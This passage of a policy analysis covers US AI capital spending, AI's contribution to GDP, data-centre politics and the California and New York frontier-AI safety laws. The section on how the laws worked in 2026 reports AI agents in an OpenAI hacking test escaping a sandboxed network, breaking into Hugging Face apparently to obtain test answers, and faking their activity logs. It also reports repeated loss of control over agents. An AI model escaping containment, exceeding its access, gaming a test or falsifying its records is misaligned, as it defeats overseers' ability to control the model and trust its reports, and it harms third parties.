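The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' own reports, and Fitzgerald compiled the guidance for 2026. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of the four calendar quarters. Other counts differ slightly. CoBank's *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning* gives $235 billion for 2024 and $400 billion for 2025.

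By the end of October, none of the four companies had given a figure for its 2027 spending. Amazon told investors it would spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

Hyperscaler spending rose from 0.3% of GDP in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). Guidance for 2026 implies roughly 2.3%, and analysts expect about 3% in each year from 2027 to 2029. By comparison, investment in telecoms peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, shortly before its collapse helped to cause a mild recession, and the housing boom reached 6.6% in 2005.

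These percentages overstate how much the companies invest in American AI, because the companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve Board economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects AI investment of about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, with just under $600 billion of it in the United States.

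### How much of US growth comes from AI

In the best-known estimate, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Excluding that investment, the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.1%, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. Furman didn't think growth would have stopped without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries might then have made up about half of the loss.

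*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributes an estimated 39% of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025 to AI, according to Gizmodo. The estimate covers research and data-centre construction as well as equipment and software.

Neither estimate subtracts imports. GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it by adding up what people, companies and governments spend, then subtracting imports because some of that money buys foreign goods. If AI spending rises by $200 billion and $120 billion of that goes on imported equipment, GDP rises by only $80 billion. In an economy of about $32 trillion, that is 0.25% of GDP instead of 0.6%.

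Imports matter here because the United States makes few of the chips and servers in its data centres. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited by Axios (2026). Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, concluded that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. Knightley tried several definitions of AI's contribution in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the Dutch bank ING, and considers the one that subtracts imports the fairest. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI investment and AI imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter of 2026.

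| Estimate | Period | AI's part in growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% | No |
| Rubinton and Patro | Third quarter of 2025 | 39% | No |
| Hatzius | 2025 | "Basically zero" | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 percentage points | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points | Yes |
| Knightley, broad definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 50% | No |
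| Knightley, narrow definition | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 36% | Yes |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Yes |

AI's share of growth can mislead when growth is weak. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2% in the fourth quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). AI contributed 0.14 percentage points, which was most of that quarter's growth but a tiny amount of output.

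BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the newest official release, puts growth at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites analysts who calculated that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off this. The calculation subtracts imports only to remove foreign production from the investment total. Growth would not have been 5.8% without them, because companies would have had far less equipment to install.

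But the net figures may be too low. Goldman says official statistics undercount investment in semiconductors but subtract imported chips in full. It expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027 if semiconductors are included and 0.2 if they aren't, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026).

AI investment also takes workers and materials from other industries. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that builders in parts of the country can't find enough workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since early 2025. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 shows home building shrinking at a 3.3% annual rate, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to competition from data centres. If AI investment fell,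 some of those workers would return to building houses, though probably not immediately.

### A backstop and a recession warning

In November 2025 officials had to say publicly how far they would go to protect the boom. On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for help with financing from banks, private equity and perhaps government. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that taxpayers would cover lenders' losses, which would let OpenAI borrow more, and more cheaply. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion.

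Friar withdrew the word within hours and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote the next day that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. But nine days before the conference, OpenAI had written to the White House asking it to widen a federal tax credit to cover data centres and AI servers. In the same letter, OpenAI suggested loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of the equipment that data centres need.

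Responding for the White House on 6 November, David Sacks said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would replace it. He also promised easier permits and more power generation. On 24 November he cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and wrote: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards."

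Sacks could refuse to rescue one company and still want to protect the whole industry. A guarantee for OpenAI would have been expensive and unpopular, whereas light regulation costs the Treasury nothing. But his figure of half of growth is close to the estimates that do not subtract imports. The import-adjusted figures for 2025 suggest that a halt to data-centre spending would have directly removed much less than half of growth.

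The warning is the clearest sign of structural power in the episode, because no company is known to have asked for it. Trump had used the same reasoning a week earlier, writing that AI investment was making the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that overregulation by the states threatened it. In December he signed an order against state AI laws. Growth was thus a stated reason for the policy, but it may not have been the deciding one, since Sacks had opposed AI rules long before the investment figures grew so large, and Republicans in Congress had tried to block state laws that spring.

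Trump's tariff exemptions for AI equipment are better evidence that officials act on the investment boom, because he likes tariffs and gave up revenue by granting the exemptions. In April 2025 he exempted servers and semiconductors from his new tariffs on most imports, and according to Axios his administration has largely continued to shield AI inputs. The first exemption also covered smartphones and laptops, so he may have wanted to keep consumer prices down. But concern about consumer prices can't explain why the chip tariff of January 2026 exempted most chips bound for American data centres.

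The companies have grown more dependent on debt since the backstop episode. Fitzgerald calculates that the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. If the boom ended now, lenders would lose more than they would have in 2025, and the pressure for a rescue would be greater.

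The federal government already lends to the electricity companies that supply data centres. In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing for American Electric Power's transmission lines. In November it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. These loans shift some of the boom's risk to taxpayers, even though no AI laboratory receives a guarantee. However, the department made similar loans before the boom, and nuclear power has support in both parties.

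### Share prices and pensions

A fall in technology shares could hurt the economy more than a fall in construction. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had provided 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many Americans own shares in these companies through index funds in their retirement accounts, and public pension funds own them too.

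Households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release. Knightley estimates that if households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, they have spent about $500 billion more in total, or around $144 billion a year. This estimate attributes the entire rise in wealth to AI, which is generous. But economists usually measure the effect of wealth as extra spending per year, and on that basis 1.5 cents per dollar would mean nearly $500 billion every year, or about 1.5% of GDP.

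Gita Gopinath, a former second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash like the one in 2000 would destroy about $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut growth by two percentage points. That supports Sacks's warning better than the investment figures do. The top fifth of households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth, according to Knightley. The losses would therefore fall mainly on the rich, but their spending keeps other people in work.

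Examples of officials dropping an AI rule because of share prices are much harder to find. California is a likely place to find one, because its income tax revenue depends heavily on capital gains and on the shares that technology companies pay their staff. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office credited enthusiasm about AI for strong tax collections and warned that the market looked overheated. But Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a frontier safety law two months earlier, though fear for the state's revenue may have made it milder.

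Anthropic's share offering has since let the public invest directly in a frontier laboratory. Ordinary savers had previously owned Anthropic mostly through shares in Amazon and Google. On 19 November 2026 the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

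That valuation implies that new shareholders got only about 5% of the company in the offering. Index funds will spread ownership further once Anthropic joins the indices they follow, and more voters will then lose money if a rule hurts its profits. A politician worried about retirement accounts would have another reason not to regulate the company. But Anthropic asks for regulation, and the new shareholders can't easily stop it from doing so. According to its filing, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust can elect most of the board. The offering is also too recent to have affected any known legislation.

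### Tax receipts and local jobs

More than 30 states try to attract data centres by exempting them from sales tax on equipment. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, gave up about $928 million through its exemption in the 2023 financial year, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission. Loudoun County, at the centre of the cluster, gets more than a third of its general revenue from data centres, so a slowdown would mean higher property taxes or fewer teachers.

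Congress has also given up revenue to encourage investment. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Because hyperscalers buy so much equipment, this has sharply lowered their tax bills for now. But the rule covers every industry and revived a provision of Trump's 2017 tax law, so Congress would probably have passed it without an AI boom.

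The Virginia audit found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 permanent staff. Construction unions therefore often support new projects, while people living nearby get little work from them. Jobs are a much weaker argument for a data centre once it has opened than while a town is deciding whether to approve it.

### Opposition to data centres

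The boom also creates opposition from residents, who object to the noise, water use, power lines and loss of farmland that come with data centers. They can stop a project by persuading a few local councillors. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of data center projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of these were delays, and a developer can often build elsewhere, so the totals overstate the investment the country lost.

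In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex land for a large project linked to Amazon that would have used city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits with a design that needed less water.

In October 2025, Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who now represents an AI infrastructure coalition, told local officials in Chandler, near Phoenix, that federal preemption was coming and that they should approve a data centre while they could still set the terms. The council rejected the project by 7 votes to 0 that December.

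Rising electricity bills spread opposition to data centres beyond the people living near them. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid for being available when demand is high. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the next year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the second year's $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centres. Utilities passed much of the cost on to households.

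Data centres don't always raise electricity prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues, in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), found that states where demand grew between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. This works only while a grid has spare capacity, and PJM, the grid operator that serves New Jersey, was running short of it. A New Jersey family can therefore fairly complain about data centres despite the national pattern.

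Politicians who supported the boom soon responded to public anger over electricity bills. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission after campaigning on electricity prices. Trump said in January 2026 that technology companies must pay their own way, and in March several companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. The pledge was voluntary, but the companies accepted an expense they could have left to other customers. Public anger won this concession within a few months, while safety groups rarely win comparable ones from the White House.

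Moratoria on construction have had less success. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause construction of large data centres until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and the legislature did not override her. Mills said a pause was appropriate in principle, but objected that the bill made no exception for a locally supported project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The veto is close to a textbook case of structural power, because Mills agreed with much of the argument for the bill and blocked it over one investment in a town that had lost its main employer.

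Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill in March 2026 to halt new AI data centres until Congress passed national AI safeguards. It had not become law by early December. Democrats then did well in the November midterm elections, raising industry fears of tighter construction rules, but Goldman told clients that the result posed only limited risks to AI investment, according to Reuters. Investors apparently expect local opposition to move and delay projects more than stop them.

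Opponents of data centres aren't necessarily allies of AI safety groups. A resident who wants a data centre moved to the next county has no reason to care how its owner tests models, but that resident's opposition still makes it riskier for a politician to be seen doing favours for technology companies.

### Which safety rules would reduce investment

Officials have published few estimates of what safety rules would cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security made one in September 2024, when it proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that train very large models or own very large computing clusters. It expected the rule, which never took effect, to cover no more than 15 companies and to require about 5,000 hours of work a year from all of them combined. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million a year.

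Industry's supporters have produced much higher estimates. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, calculated that the European Union's planned law would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The researchers whose cost figures Mueller used objected that he had applied them far too widely. The highest costs were for companies that sold high-risk systems and had no quality controls, but most AI products wouldn't be high-risk and many companies already had such controls. Mueller's estimate also concerns a broad law on AI products, so it is a poor guide to the cost of American rules for a few frontier developers.

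If complying with rules that require safety plans and incident reports took a 50-person team costing $25 million a year, that would equal what the four hyperscalers together invest in about 16 minutes. Ordinary construction problems affect investment far more. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion, 200 times the cost of that team, because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. California's safety law took effect in January 2026, and by October the four companies had raised their combined spending guidance for the year by about $80 billion or more. They might have raised it further without the law, but the law clearly didn't stop them from planning to spend more.

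A compulsory delay before release would cost more. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so a $10 billion cluster on the same schedule loses about $4.6 million in value a day. If a 30-day test left the cluster idle, the developer would lose $137 million, or 1.4% of what it paid. In practice, the developer would use the chips to serve customers or train another model. The larger loss would be a month's sales of the new model, although if a rule delayed every American developer equally, each would lose fewer customers than if it were delayed alone.

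Export controls mostly affect where chips go. If Nvidia sells fewer chips to China while American companies are waiting for them, American investment could even rise. If supply later caught up with demand, Nvidia would lose sales, which would hurt its shareholders, but Sacks warned about a different loss.

The cost of liability is harder to estimate. A law that made developers pay for any catastrophe their models helped cause might cost a company almost nothing in most years and bankrupt it in a single year. Insurers have little experience to use in setting premiums, and a laboratory with few assets might take a risk that a hyperscaler, with more to lose, would avoid.

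The investment argument is strongest against a cap on computing power or a long pause in training. Companies could still use existing data centres to serve customers, but much of the planned construction depends on models getting better, as companies expect. They have also committed to purchases years in advance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of these commitments, and it would still owe much of that money if a law left it with no use for the equipment.

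## State AI safety laws in California and New York

Since 2024, state legislators have proposed reporting rules for frontier AI developers, liability, and limits on what they may release, but mostly the reporting rules have become law. Reporting costs a developer very little, while liability and release limits could cost it a great deal. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a broad bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to weaken it. Because the drafts are public, readers can see which provisions were removed and sometimes who wanted them removed.

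### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His early text placed duties on developers and on the companies that rent them computing power, and created a state body to oversee them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and allowed the attorney general to seek fines before a model had hurt anyone.

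Open-source programmers and start-ups complained that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Over the summer Wiener limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train and excused developers from shutting down copies they no longer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying someone else's model would become responsible for the result.

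Anthropic's requests are the easiest to trace. In a July letter, it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the new agency and stopped the attorney general from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. On 15 August, an Assembly committee removed the agency and the perjury penalty, and limited most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. It also changed the developers' duty from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care". Six days later, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

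The final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the bill's requirements. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the attorney general could sue for damages and for a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations.

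Most of the industry opposed even this version. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, wrote to Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that the federal government should handle AI safety. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving. Google and Meta also sent critical letters, and the start-up investor Y Combinator organised another from about 140 start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill and hired a lobbying firm where Jason Kinney, an old friend of Newsom's, was a partner. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had invested in, argued that the bill would hurt universities and open-source research.

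Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, more than 100 employees of leading laboratories, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most expensive models, as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That argument is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on even fewer companies. He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards whether or not anyone used a model for something risky. That objection doesn't apply to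 SB 53, which sets no safety standards.

Newsom's veto message mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect". These remarks could reflect structural power, but they could also be the result of lobbying, because OpenAI and others had been making the same argument to him for weeks.

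### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on rules for frontier models. Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. In June 2025 they recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices but disclose them and let outsiders check them. SB 53 was then a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt it around the group's advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. His office also said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning promises on safety testing that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

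The July 2025 draft went further than those promises. It would have made developers hire outside auditors every year to check that they followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to California State Assembly staff. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model, though they wouldn't have needed that ability. Legislators had dropped the audits by September.

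The final law has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when it releases the model. If the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Assembly staff noted that the law doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures.

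Every three months, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

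The revenue test protects universities and small companies, but it also exempts well-funded laboratories that sell nothing from most of SB 53's requirements. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product. If it trained a model above the threshold, SB 53 would require little more than a basic report and notice of serious incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have applied in full.

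The Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI opposed SB 53 and asked for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of this, as the law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting standards that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's.

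Anthropic endorsed the bill and already published the kind of framework it required. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law protects. The law now covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

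### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Like SB 1047, it forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it gave them 72 hours to report incidents. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* also lists audits among the bill's requirements. Technology trade groups urged Governor Hochul to veto it.

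Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders promised to amend it in the next session. She wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and much of their text came from California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, they adopted California's revenue test, delayed enforcement until January 2027, and lowered the maximum fines. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

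The fines fell by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million, more likely because Hochul wanted to match California than because of vagueness. Vagueness is a fair reason to rewrite a duty, but the two amounts are equally specific. Companies had complained for years about conflicting state laws, and Trump had ordered action against such laws eight days before she signed.

New York kept some stricter rules. Its law keeps the 72-hour deadline and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could therefore make the law tougher without another vote in the legislature.

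### What was proposed and what survived

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | As SB 53, with an exemption for universities |
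| Before release | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow own framework; report on each model | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish and follow own framework; report on each model |
| Liability for harm | State could sue for damages | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
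| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None (July draft: every year from 2030) | Audit duty | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
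| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial services department |

The two New York columns show most clearly how the range of laws that could be enacted narrowed. The legislature had enough votes to pass the stronger text, with the release ban and the larger fines, but Hochul got both removed by threatening a veto. In California the legislature had also passed SB 1047, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom on a second bill "that he would sign".

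Lobbying records give only limited evidence of how companies influenced the laws. California requires organisations to disclose which bills they lobbied on and how much they paid in total, but not which clauses they wanted removed. Letters are more useful, but the private talks that settled the final text of both laws produced few of them.

### Did industry weaken the laws, or did drafters improve them?

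SB 1047 had real faults. Nobody could say with confidence in 2024 what "reasonable care" against an AI-assisted bioweapon involved, so a court might have had to decide after a disaster. This uncertainty could have led a cautious company to hold back a harmless model, or a careless one to assume it had done enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

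*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen researchers on how to implement SB 53, makes a similar case. It argues that a government that acts early may lock in useless rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected, and that disclosure gives officials evidence for better rules later. Several people involved have a stake in that approach. Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's group, co-wrote the report and now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

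Disclosure can also constrain what a company does, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they have a reason to keep them loose. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording was ambiguous.

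If the drafters were mainly learning, their changes should follow the advice of Newsom's expert group. Dropping the shutdown duty fits this, since the group had not asked for one and developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. But the drafters also dropped the audit clause, which Assembly staff had presented as a way to carry out the group's recommendations on outside assessment, and which gave auditors more than four years to prepare. The group had not endorsed any particular bill, but this change moved SB 53 away from its advice and towards what the bill's opponents wanted.

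The lower fines are also hard to explain as the result of drafters learning. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. A drafter who had come to believe in disclosure would still want a penalty that deters companies from lying.

The move from safety standards to disclosure probably owes a good deal to sincere changes of mind, while the audits and large fines appear to have been dropped in exchange for two governors' signatures. No public document shows a company setting those terms. Newsom may have wanted a moderate record for a presidential campaign, or he may have agreed with Li. But the industry focused its lobbying on the governors, who could veto the bills, and it disliked the provisions that were dropped.

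### How the laws have worked in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its first serious test came in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, which drew on OpenAI's account, the models were confined to a network whose only internet access was through a service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one that was online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently because they guessed it held the answers to their test. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part.

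Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" at which OpenAI would have had to report it to the state. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The research group METR said the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than provoke deception, the state could have argued that the deception category applied.

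Wiener, who was running for Congress with donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its audits would have begun only in 2026, and the first might not have been finished by July. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. Earlier reports might have mattered more, because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and a regulator told then could have asked questions two months before the attack.

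On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would probably miss a model that escaped its test environment and only posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, as another OpenAI model had, or agents that took over parts of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI was by then in serious trouble over the attack, and a rule that also bound its competitors would do it little harm. In November Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed serious incident reporting among the things California needed to improve.

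Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies obey SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary of them isn't due until January 2027. No company is known to have been fined under the law so far.

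The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, mainly under older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give investigators details of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

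Four advocacy groups had brought a wider case days earlier. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police. SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue, but they can sue under the unfair competition law if they first show that they lost money or property.

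Developers had kept new liability out of SB 53 but still faced liability under older laws. Those laws may be worse for them in one respect, because a judge in a nuisance case can order a company to change how it tests models, while SB 53 specifies what a company must publish and caps each fine at $1 million. But courts are slow, and neither case had produced a ruling by early December.

Other states have mostly followed California's final text, which Newsom called a blueprint for them when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois has enacted its own law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. Similar laws make compliance cheaper, but if states copy California's definitions, their laws will have the same gaps.

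California lawmakers want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). This goes beyond the yearly audits proposed in SB 1047. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so if the bill passes, a new governor will decide whether to sign it.

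## The attempts to block state AI laws

Republicans in Washington tried three times in 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI. They put a moratorium in the budget bill and later tried to add one to the defence bill, but both attempts failed in Congress. In December Trump pursued the same aim with an executive order that relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. The largest technology companies wanted state laws preempted, so the two failures in Congress are among the industry's clearest defeats in this period.

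### The ten-year moratorium

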